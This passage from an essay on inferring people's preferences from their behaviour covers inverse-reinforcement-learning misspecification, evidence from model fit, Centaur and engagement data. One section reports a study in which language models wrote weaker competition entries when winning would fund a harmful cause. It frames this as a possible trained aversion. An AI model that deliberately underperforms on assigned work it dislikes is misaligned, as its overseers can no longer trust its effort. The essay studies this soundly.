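where k is the number of actions and R the largest possible reward. This limit shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor, but it can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it comes to 9.1. An imitator that ignored the person and picked evenly among the five actions would have a divergence of at most log 5, or 1.6. A similar limit applies to people with false beliefs about what their actions lead to.

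### Tests with simulated and real players

Since the limits are loose, experiments are a better guide to the size of the errors. Hong and colleagues first simulated people crossing a small grid towards a goal worth 3, past lava that traps anyone who steps in it. A waypoint was worth only 1 but was often easier to reach, and stopping there meant giving up the goal. Three moves in ten went in a direction the person hadn't chosen. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too readily, while others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. The observer had to infer what the goal was worth, assuming softmax choice with accurate beliefs and normal patience. On all three layouts, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence, and small divergences led to small errors.

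The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways or were still learning to play.

Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed skilful play would probably place the pad too close to the middle. Hong and colleagues trained a behavioural clone on the ten players' combined records and treated it as the true human. They gave the observer a series of models that mixed near-perfect play with the clone. The error in the inferred position shrank as the clone's share grew, and no small divergence from the clone produced a large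 error.

These results are encouraging, but the test was easy in some ways. The observer had to infer only one number, and the players had been told where to land. The mixtures also moved the observer's model directly towards the clone, where it was correct by construction. Researchers trying to improve a model of human behaviour don't know the right answer in advance and may correct one bias while introducing another.

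### Measuring the distance between preferences

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic, partly because they measure errors in the reward differently. They object that the ordinary distance between two rewards is a poor measure of whether they agree. The pair (+0.05, −0.05) is 0.14 from (−0.05, +0.05), which reverses the preference, but 7.0 from (+5, −5), which expresses the same preference in larger units.

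Skalse and Abate use a measure called STARC instead, which compares two rewards in three steps:

1. For each reward, find the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution, the changes that leave the ranking of policies alone.
2. Divide each result by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards. In a simple example, each kitchen evening is one choice among three orders. If the person chooses by softmax, their frequencies give values of 1.95 for DSR, 0.69 for SDR and 0 for SRD. The distance from these values is 0.18 for the "dishes first" model and 0.34 for the "rubbish last" model.

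A small STARC distance also limits the harm a wrong reward can do, because a program that improves its policy according to that reward can lose only a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, there are always two policies for which choosing by the wrong reward leads to a substantial loss.

Skalse and Abate then prove that small errors in behaviour are harmless exactly when very different rewards always produce very different policies. If two very different rewards led to nearly the same policy, a small error could make an observer mistake one for the other. No decision rule meets this condition if it is continuous, meaning that a slight change in reward changes behaviour only slightly. Softmax choice is continuous, so it fails the condition. In the two-option example, if the rewards shrink from 0.05 to 0.005, opposite preferences produce choice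 probabilities only half a percentage point apart, and shrinking the rewards further can make this gap as small as we like.

In a longer paper from the same year, Skalse and Abate accept that this proof causes trouble only for rewards very close to zero, which they think few people are likely to have. A minimum reward size could exclude these cases, but it has to apply to what remains after the first step of the STARC calculation, not to the raw numbers. Raw rewards of 10.05 and 9.95 are large, yet they lead to the same choices as +0.05 and −0.05, and swapping them still reverses the preference.

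Very strong preferences cause a similar problem. Suppose the neighbour who always does DSR values the three orders at 20, 10 and 0. Under softmax choice, they would depart from DSR about once in 60 years. They would depart just as rarely if the values were 20, 0 and 10, although the STARC distance between the two rewards is 0.5. Between these extremes, softmax behaviour is much more informative. When the person in the kitchen starts with the dishes on 70 per cent of evenings, an error of one percentage point in that rate changes the inferred weight by only about 0.05.

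### Slightly wrong about patience or beliefs

Skalse and Abate also show that a slightly wrong discount factor can cause a large error. Under the usual decision rules, if the observer's discount factor is wrong at all, the STARC distance between the inferred and true preferences is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. The proof uses potential shaping, which adds bonuses and repayments that cancel at only one discount factor.

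Ordinary decisions can have this structure too. Suppose someone can borrow £900 now and repay £1,000 next year, and each pound counts as one unit of reward. With β at 0.9, the loan is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0 to them, so under softmax choice they accept half of such offers. An observer who assumes β is 0.89 values the loan at 10. To explain why the person turns down half the offers, the observer has to conclude that borrowing itself carries a penalty of 10 units of reward. If the sums were ten times larger, this mistaken penalty would be 100. The observer's model would fit the choices perfectly in both cases.

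An error of 0.01 is modest for this field, because published estimates of how quickly people discount the future vary widely. Many behavioural scientists also think people discount hyperbolically, in which case no single β is correct.

Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for errors about what people's actions lead to, and it also applies when the observer misjudges the person's beliefs. If someone bets £1,000 on sunshine at even odds, changing their estimate of the chance of sun from 50 to 51 per cent raises the bet's expected value from £0 to £20. An observer who gets that estimate wrong by one percentage point would have to attribute the £20 difference to a liking or dislike for gambling.

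Skalse and Abate had already shown in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a wrong noise level does much less harm. Assuming too much or too little randomness only rescales the inferred rewards, so the STARC distance is zero, as long as the noise level is constant. If someone chooses less carefully at night because they are tired, an observer who assumes a single noise level could mistake the tiredness for a weaker preference.

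### Why the two papers disagree

The theorems in the two papers don't contradict each other, because they measure error differently. Swapping the rewards of +0.05 and −0.05 produces a squared error of only 0.02, but a STARC distance of 1, the largest possible. The squared error is small because the rewards differ by so little, while the STARC distance is large because the observer has the preference order backwards. STARC is the better measure for recovering a person's preference order, but it can't show whether the person would mind the mistake much.

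They also differ over what counts as a small error in the decision rule. In the loan example, the discount factors 0.89 and 0.9 differ by only 0.01. Yet given the person's true reward, the observer's model predicts that the person will accept nearly every loan, and D is about 4.3. Hong and colleagues would count this as a very large error, so their theorem allows the inferred reward to be very wrong too.

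Hong and colleagues also assume that only one set of reward parameters fits best, and treat whether this is true as a separate question. Skalse and Abate object that it is false in most real cases. The theorem depends on this assumption. If potential shaping can change the parameters without changing behaviour, the curvature in that direction is zero, so c is zero and the theorem sets no limit on the error in the inferred parameters. An analyst can get a positive c by restricting the reward to a few features, but this risks excluding the true reward.

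Finally, Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every reward, so a single implausible pair of rewards can break it, whereas Hong and colleagues' limit is an average over the records a person might produce. As a compromise, Skalse and Abate suggest choosing a set of rewards that very probably includes the true one and proving robustness only within that set. This could give a useful guarantee for a person with a simple reward and a program that looks for simple rewards, but someone would have to justify the choice of set.

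Skalse and Abate are right that a near match guarantees very little by itself. But Hong and colleagues' experiments give some reason to expect small errors in the inferred preference when an analyst has a nearly correct decision rule and only a few plausible rewards to choose from.

### What an analyst can check

An analyst can calculate the curvature from the fitted model. Villin and colleagues use it to identify which parts of a reward the demonstrations can determine. A few demonstrations are enough in a direction of high curvature, but no number is enough if the curvature is zero. In the kitchen, the curvature for "dishes first" at the fitted weight is 0.21. It is zero for a change that raises the weight on "dishes first" and lowers the weight on "sweeping not first" by the same amount.

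The analyst can also look at the choice frequencies and refit the model under other plausible discount factors and beliefs. If frequencies are close to equal or close to zero, small errors could reverse part of the ranking. Some conclusions hold when the discount factor changes. For example, DSR still ranks first if only clean dishes count. But the apparent dislike of borrowing disappears when β is 0.9 and becomes a liking when β is higher.

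No such check can show that the true reward is among those under consideration, or that the assumed decision rule is close to the person's own. Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee for people who act on a slightly mistaken version of their reward. If one such nearby reward explains what the person does in every available environment, the inferred reward works in those environments with an extra loss roughly proportional to the person's own loss. More demonstrations don't remove this extra loss. The guarantee is narrow because the mistaken reward may have to be extremely close to the true one. With the settings in their experiments, the two could differ by only about 0.000005, while the reward weights can have an overall size of up to 1.

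The effects of some errors in the assumed decision rule fade with time. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies an observer who infers rewards from someone still learning which of four options pays best. In one test, the observer was wrong about how uncertain the learner had been about one option at the start. The resulting errors were largest early on and generally shrank as the learner gained experience and relied less on initial beliefs. The effects of assuming the wrong discount factor wouldn't fade this way, because the discount factor affects the person's late choices as much as their early ones.

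*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a program on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them. The program learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, so nobody has to specify a decision rule, and the behaviour can be far from optimal. But the training examples need correct rewards, which researchers rarely have for real people.

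## When a close match counts as evidence of a preference

An observer can rarely establish all five premises, but a match can still be evidence of a preference. A cough is evidence of bronchitis even though other illnesses cause coughing, but it is weaker evidence if people with those illnesses cough often. Similarly, a match is weaker evidence of a preference if it would have been likely even if the person had wanted something else.

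### Comparing rival accounts

Take two accounts, A and B, of what a person wants and how they act on it. Bayes' theorem gives

odds on A over B after the record = odds before × P(record | A) / P(record | B)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a match if the person has preference A, divided by its probability if they have a rival preference B. The match supports A over B only to the extent that it is more likely under A. If it is equally likely under both, the ratio is one, and the observer should be no more confident in A than before, however close the match.

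In the old kitchen, the ratio between "dishes early" and "sweeping late" stays at one, because both motives predict the same proportions. In the house with the back door, one evening of dishes, then sweeping, then rubbish multiplies the odds on "dishes early" by 35/14, or 2.5. If the person does the rubbish first the next evening, then the dishes, then the sweeping, the odds are multiplied by 10/24, which returns them roughly to where they started. If the person is in fact putting off sweeping, ten evenings in that house would typically favour "sweeping late" by about nine to one.

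If A's average loss (negative log-likelihood) is lower than B's by d per evening, the ratio after n evenings is exp(nd). The frequency copy's average loss is 0.80 and the random imitator's is 0.90, so the ratio after ten evenings is exp(10 × 0.10), or about 2.7. A perfect match on frequencies is therefore only modest evidence that the person isn't choosing at random.

Each of the five premises can fail because some rival account also fits the record. Each failure therefore suggests an observation to look for.

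| What may be wrong | A rival account | An observation that could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The measure of the match | The program knows about kitchens but not about this person | Whether it beats the baseline on the free choices |
| Constraint or habit | The hot water runs out at eight | The order on evenings when the hot water lasts |
| The preference | The person is putting off sweeping | The order where sweeping can come last |
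| The decision rule | The person means to sweep first but forgets | What the person does after a reminder |
| The size of the error | The person slightly prefers the opposite order | A choice where the order matters more to them |

The ratio compares only accounts somebody has thought of. If the person starts with the dishes because a favourite radio programme is on, the observations could strongly favour "dishes early" over "sweeping late" even though neither is right.

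### What a good fit leaves out

In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, the psychologists Roberts and Pashler (2000) criticise the common practice of supporting a theory by showing that it closely fits the data after researchers adjust its parameters. The fit alone doesn't show how flexible the theory is, how firmly the data rule out results the theory can't fit, or how likely other results were.

All of these gaps matter in the kitchen example. The model with two weights was certain to fit perfectly. Ten evenings don't rule out much either, since starting with the dishes on seven of them is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a long-run rate anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent. A match on sweeping before rubbish was also inevitable.

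The likelihood ratio can take flexibility into account. To find how likely a flexible account made the record, we average over everything the account allowed, instead of using only the settings that turned out to fit best. Suppose an account says that the person follows the three orders in some fixed proportions, and treats all possible proportions as equally plausible at the start. It gives a particular sequence of ten evenings, with seven DSR, two SDR and one SRD, a probability of

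2! × 7! × 2! × 1! / 12! ≈ 0.00004

The random imitator gives the same sequence a probability of 0.5⁷ × 0.25³, or about 0.00012. The sequence is now almost three times as probable under the random imitator as under the flexible account, even though the flexible account includes the proportions that fit perfectly. The flexible account does worse because it would have fitted any other proportions equally well.

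Roberts and Pashler recommend identifying the outcomes a theory rules out and then checking whether any of them could plausibly have happened. Bronars's test applies much the same idea to choices by checking whether random shoppers would pass as rational. Vanpaemel (2020) also argues, in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, that a fit strongly supports a theory only if the theory might plausibly have failed.

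Roberts and Pashler also claimed that no theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress. Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe offered six counterexamples, including Johannes Kepler's work in astronomy. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answer that the examples from outside psychology support their advice, because it was clear how those theories could have turned out wrong. The argument about flexibility holds whoever is right about the history.

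### Centaur and changed conditions

Predicting behaviour in new conditions is a stronger test than fitting an existing record. The model-aeroplane study included a small test of this kind. Centaur, a language model that predicts human choices in psychology experiments, is a much larger attempt.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made Centaur by training the language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices. The choices came from over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, which the researchers had written out in ordinary language. They trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants. On the rest, its average loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had developed for particular experiments. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 64 and 57 per cent for the choices people actually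 made.

Centaur also predicted choices well in some new conditions. After training on an experiment about spaceships looking for treasure, it predicted choices in a version about magic carpets with a loss of 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a specialised model. In a gambling task with three options, a number that did not appear in its training data, its loss was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the specialised model.

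These results are strong evidence that Centaur predicts people's choices better than the specialised models do. They don't support any particular account of what the participants wanted, because Centaur has no separate reward function. A rival explanation of its success is that people's choices follow patterns, such as repetition, that a program can learn without using the rest of the experiment. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu raised this possibility in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025).

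Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the explanation on four of the tasks that Centaur predicted best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J", Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they left only the sequence of past choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two, so a program that had learned only how choices follow one another could have done the same. But Centaur did worse in all these conditions than with the original text, so it was not relying on past choices alone.

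Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated the test more widely. They trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data and removed information in stages, using eight of the models and 27 experiments. If a participant has k options, random guessing has a loss of log k, so the share of the model's advantage over guessing that survives a removal is

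(log k − loss after removal) / (log k − original loss)

Without instructions, the models retained 0.84 on average. Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what participants saw and the results they got with vague phrases such as "some points". The figure fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only the choices and a minimal description of the options, it was −0.26. Past choices alone are therefore not enough in most of these experiments, although they may be in some of the tasks the critics picked.

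Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This barely changed the models' predictions in an experiment with independent trials, but it did change them in one where each question depended on the previous answer. All fourteen models beat the best language model that lacked this training at predicting new participants in familiar experiments, but only three did so in 18 new experiments. Oh and Gobet conclude that such models can help estimate how predictable people are in familiar experiments, but don't explain how people choose.

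A harder test is to let the program make all the choices itself. Suppose someone plays the left-hand of two slot machines 55 times, notices that the other now pays better, and plays that one 45 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but if it made the choices itself, it would never leave its first machine. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur on a similar task, using choices from a simulated learner. Centaur predicted the learner's choices better than the original Llama did. But when each model made its own choices, Centaur adapted less clearly than Llama after the better machine changed, and in some runs it never switched.

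The two teams also reached different conclusions about the "horizon task", in which people choose between two machines either once or six times. People with six choices explore more at first because they can use what they learn in later choices. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's average score was close to people's (54.1 compared with 52.8) and that it explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it failed to reproduce the effect of having more choices left. Hou (2026), in *S1CogBench*, reports a similar weakness in all eight models tested for it, including Minitaur, a smaller model trained on Centaur's data. Minitaur predicted people's choices nearly as well as a learning model fitted to other participants (a loss of 0.409 compared with 0.400), yet it responded less than people did to the extra choices. A model can therefore closely match people's single choices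 but miss one of the reasons behind them, which here is that information is more useful when more choices remain.

Other critics accept the predictions but object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur is given the start of a story about a participant and predicts how it continues, rather than taking part in the experiment. If so, Centaur can predict the participants' choices without having their preferences, just as a novelist needn't want a bribe to predict that a character will take one.

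### Changing the reward

If someone acts for the sake of a reward, changing the reward should change what they do. This test is often easier to run on an imitator, by altering the reward information in its input and measuring how much worse its predictions become. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) examined whether the result also holds for the people the imitator learned from.

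Xie used simulated people, so the source of their choices was known. In the first task, they chose 200 times among four options whose payoffs drifted. A weight between 0 and 1 set how much past payoffs influenced their choices, compared with a tendency to repeat or avoid their last choice. At a weight of 1, only the payoffs mattered. They took the option that looked best on 90 per cent of rounds and picked at random on the rest.

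For each of seven weights, Xie trained four predictors on 1,000 simulated people and tested them on 250 others. Three were neural networks: a GRU, which processes a sequence one step at a time; a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models; and LLaMA, a ready-made language model that Xie trained further. The fourth was a simple learning model with two parameters.

When only payoffs mattered, LLaMA's loss was 0.392. A version of LLaMA trained without any payoff information still reached 0.475, far better than the 1.386 of random guessing, because past choices partly reveal past payoffs. For example, someone who has picked the third option ten times in a row has probably been getting good payoffs from it.

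Xie then kept each person's choices but replaced the payoffs in the input with another simulated person's. For comparison, Xie gave the same altered input to the true process, the rule that had generated the choices.

| Predictor | Loss with the real payoffs | Increase after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| True process | 0.356 | 2.067 |
| LLaMA | 0.392 | 0.194 |
| GRU | 0.412 | 0.458 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.084 |

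The true process gives a probability of 92.5 per cent to the option that looks best and 2.5 per cent to each of the others. With the real payoffs, the person chose the option it rated most likely about 92 per cent of the time. Its loss after the replacement implies that this fell to about 35 per cent, and the loss on each miss is −log 0.025, or 3.69. LLaMA's predictions hardly got worse, because it could still use the real choices. These people cared only about payoffs, but someone who ran the test only on LLaMA would conclude that they cared little about them.

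Better prediction didn't guarantee a more faithful response to the change. Xie measured the error between each predictor's shift in probabilities and the true process's shift. The simple learning model predicted choices worse than LLaMA, with a loss of 0.556, but had a smaller error, at 0.407 compared with 0.539. In a second task, people searched a grid of 25 squares where neighbouring squares had similar payoffs. LLaMA did better than the simple model on both measures in this task, with a loss of 1.946 against 2.182 and an error of 0.368 against 0.487. All three networks reacted too little to the change in the second task, with losses rising by between 0.015 and 0.715, compared with 1.504 for the true process.

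Xie trained LLaMA only once for each condition, and the altered records are artificial, because real people who received different payoffs would have gone on to make different choices. Xie presents the result as a counterexample to an inference, not as evidence about how real people choose. It still affects how we should interpret Oh and Gobet's result. Their models' predictions depended heavily on what participants saw and earned, but this doesn't measure how much the participants' own choices depended on it. To find out whether a person values something, a researcher has to change it for that person and observe what they choose.

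### Preferences that don't work as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, made this kind of change for seven language models whose preferences they had measured. They first asked the models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from one country or another, or enacting one policy or another. They fitted a utility to each outcome so that a larger gap in utility meant a more predictable choice. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices they had held back, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and type of outcome.

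This is an impressive match, but it has at least two possible explanations. The models may want some outcomes more than others, or they may just answer this kind of question consistently. Asking more questions of the same kind would do little to show which is right. But if the models want the outcomes in a way that motivates them, they might work harder to bring about the ones they want more.

Zhou and Ackerman therefore asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Other language models judged the two entries without knowing which outcome each would fund.

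Across 8,400 pairs, the entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties, with a 95 per cent interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. When Zhou and Ackerman added an explicit appeal for effort, the entries won 76.8 per cent of the time, with a reliable benefit in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could do better and the judges could tell. If the preferred outcomes had been even a fifth as effective as the appeal, their entries would have won about 55 per cent of the time, which is outside the interval.

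The models did respond to some consequences. When winning would fund a cause that most people would consider harmful, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries written with no cause attached. The researchers chose causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so the low win rate may reflect that training more than any preference the models had.

One could object that a preference need not make anyone work harder. A translator may prefer one charity to another and translate equally well for both. The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations, so the fitted utilities may predict some kinds of behaviour. Someone who identifies preferences with patterns in choice can say the models have the preferences, but only within a narrow range of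 choices. Dietrich and List count a state as a preference because of its part in motivating action. On their account, the result is evidence against the stronger claim that these models have goals they will work towards.

### Recovering preferences that are already known

Another way to test a method is to apply it to cases where the preferences are already known. If it recovers them, its success in other cases is less likely to be due to a chance fit. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) applied this test to a model of how people learn what others value.

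In their experiments, a chooser picks one of two ways to pay themselves and another person. In the simplest version of the model, the chooser's utility is

V_self × own payoff + V_other × the other person's payoff

and the chooser follows a softmax rule. An observer starts with a range of possible weights. After each choice, the observer multiplies the probability of every pair of weights by the probability that someone with those weights would have made that choice.

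Four characters from the study illustrate this. Suppose a chooser gives up 2 points so that the other person gains 4, and later accepts an option that adds 2 points for the chooser and 4 for the other person. With a standard amount of randomness, these choices have the following probabilities.

| Character | V_self, V_other | Gives up 2, other gains 4 | Gains 2, other gains 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1, 1 | 0.881 | 0.998 |
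| Selfish | 1, 0 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Competitive | 1, −1 | 0.002 | 0.119 |
| Masochistic | −1, 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 |

The first choice favours the utilitarian over the selfish character by 7.4 to one, but it doesn't separate the utilitarian from the masochist, who gives up points for a different reason, so repeating it would never rule out the masochist. The second choice favours the utilitarian over the masochist by 8.4 to one but hardly separates the utilitarian from the selfish character. Together, the choices favour the utilitarian over each of these two characters by 8.4 to one.

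Stanley and colleagues simulated 945 pairings of a chooser and an observer. After 24 choices, the observers' estimates of how much the choosers valued the other person's payoff had a correlation of 0.886 with the true values. The correlation was between 0.93 and 0.95 for the most consistent choosers and between 0.80 and 0.84 for the most erratic. These are good results, but the observers used the same utility formula and softmax rule as the choosers. The simulation therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions are correct, but doesn't test whether they are correct for people.

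The researchers then asked 83 people to watch the four characters and predict their next actions. The characters were computer programs with fixed preferences. The model described people's predictions with a total loss of 5,811, compared with 10,684 for a version that never learned and 12,058 for one that used only the latest choice. It also beat more than 15,000 models that sorted the characters into a few types, the best of which had a loss of about 8,470. This supports the model as an account of how people infer preferences, but the total loss doesn't measure whether those inferences are correct.

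In a second experiment, 73 people played with one another. The fitted utilities suggest that people typically care roughly nine times as much about their own payoff as about a stranger's. There was no independent record of these people's preferences to check that figure against, so confidence in it depends on the simulations and on how well the formula describes people. Candon and colleagues' pizza study came closer to testing whether a method can recover people's known preferences, but its participants had picked those preferences from a set.

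### Comparing what people do with what they say

Researchers can also ask people what they want. Social media offers a good test, because platforms commonly infer preferences from clicks, likes and shares.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who got news from social media. They compared the posts participants engaged with in a mock feed with what they said they wanted, using an independent rating of each news source's reliability. Participants said they wanted high-quality information but often engaged with low-quality posts. When they were then asked to design a feed for an imaginary person, they chose higher-quality posts than those in a feed built to maximise engagement, and rated the result as more satisfying.

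Kim and colleagues wanted to learn how people explain gaps between their words and their behaviour, so they deliberately left out anyone whose words and behaviour agreed. The study therefore can't show how common such gaps are, and its final sample was only 20 people. People designing a feed for somebody else may be less tempted to make themselves look good, but they may also choose worthier reading than they would want for themselves.

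A larger study supports the same conclusion. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected with the most recent posts from the accounts that people followed. The algorithm showed more emotional and hostile political content, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. So a program could predict clicks very well and still be wrong about what people would choose to see. Some kinds of engagement may be more misleading than others. An angry reply and a bookmark, for example, probably shouldn't count equally as signs that someone wants to see similar posts. 404 Media (2026) reports that a newer study of the platform, now called X, also distinguishes between types of engagement.

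The objection is that stated preferences can mislead too. People may say they want serious news because it sounds responsible, or may not know what they would enjoy. Someone who claims to want documentaries but watches comedies every night might be wrong about themselves, and a service that offered only documentaries would then serve them badly. Following stated preferences can also have side effects. Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced angry and hostile content but might show people more of what they already agreed with.

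Asking better questions can help researchers learn what people want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds based on an interview and feeds based on a structured form, comparing each with a standard feed. People preferred the interview-based feed 48 per cent of the time and the standard one 29 per cent of the time, with no preference in the remaining cases. For the form, the figures were 33 and 28 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Asking people to judge the resulting feed is also a better test than accepting their first description of what they want, because they can reject a feed that matches their words but disappoints them.

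Asking people about a choice afterwards helps distinguish their preferences from temptation and mistakes. If the smoker says every morning for a year that they regret each cigarette, that is evidence against the simple account that they want to smoke overall. Giving the morning view more weight than the evening one is still a normative assumption.

Words and actions tend to mislead in different ways, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either alone. Suppose that 60 per cent of people who are putting off sweeping would say so if asked, and that 10 per cent of people who want the dishes done early would give the same answer. That answer would favour "sweeping late" by six to one, about as much as eight evenings in the new house typically would. An observer with both kinds of evidence could multiply the two ratios if their errors were independent. They might not be, since someone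 who shares serious articles in public and tells a researcher that they want serious news may be trying to make the same impression both times.
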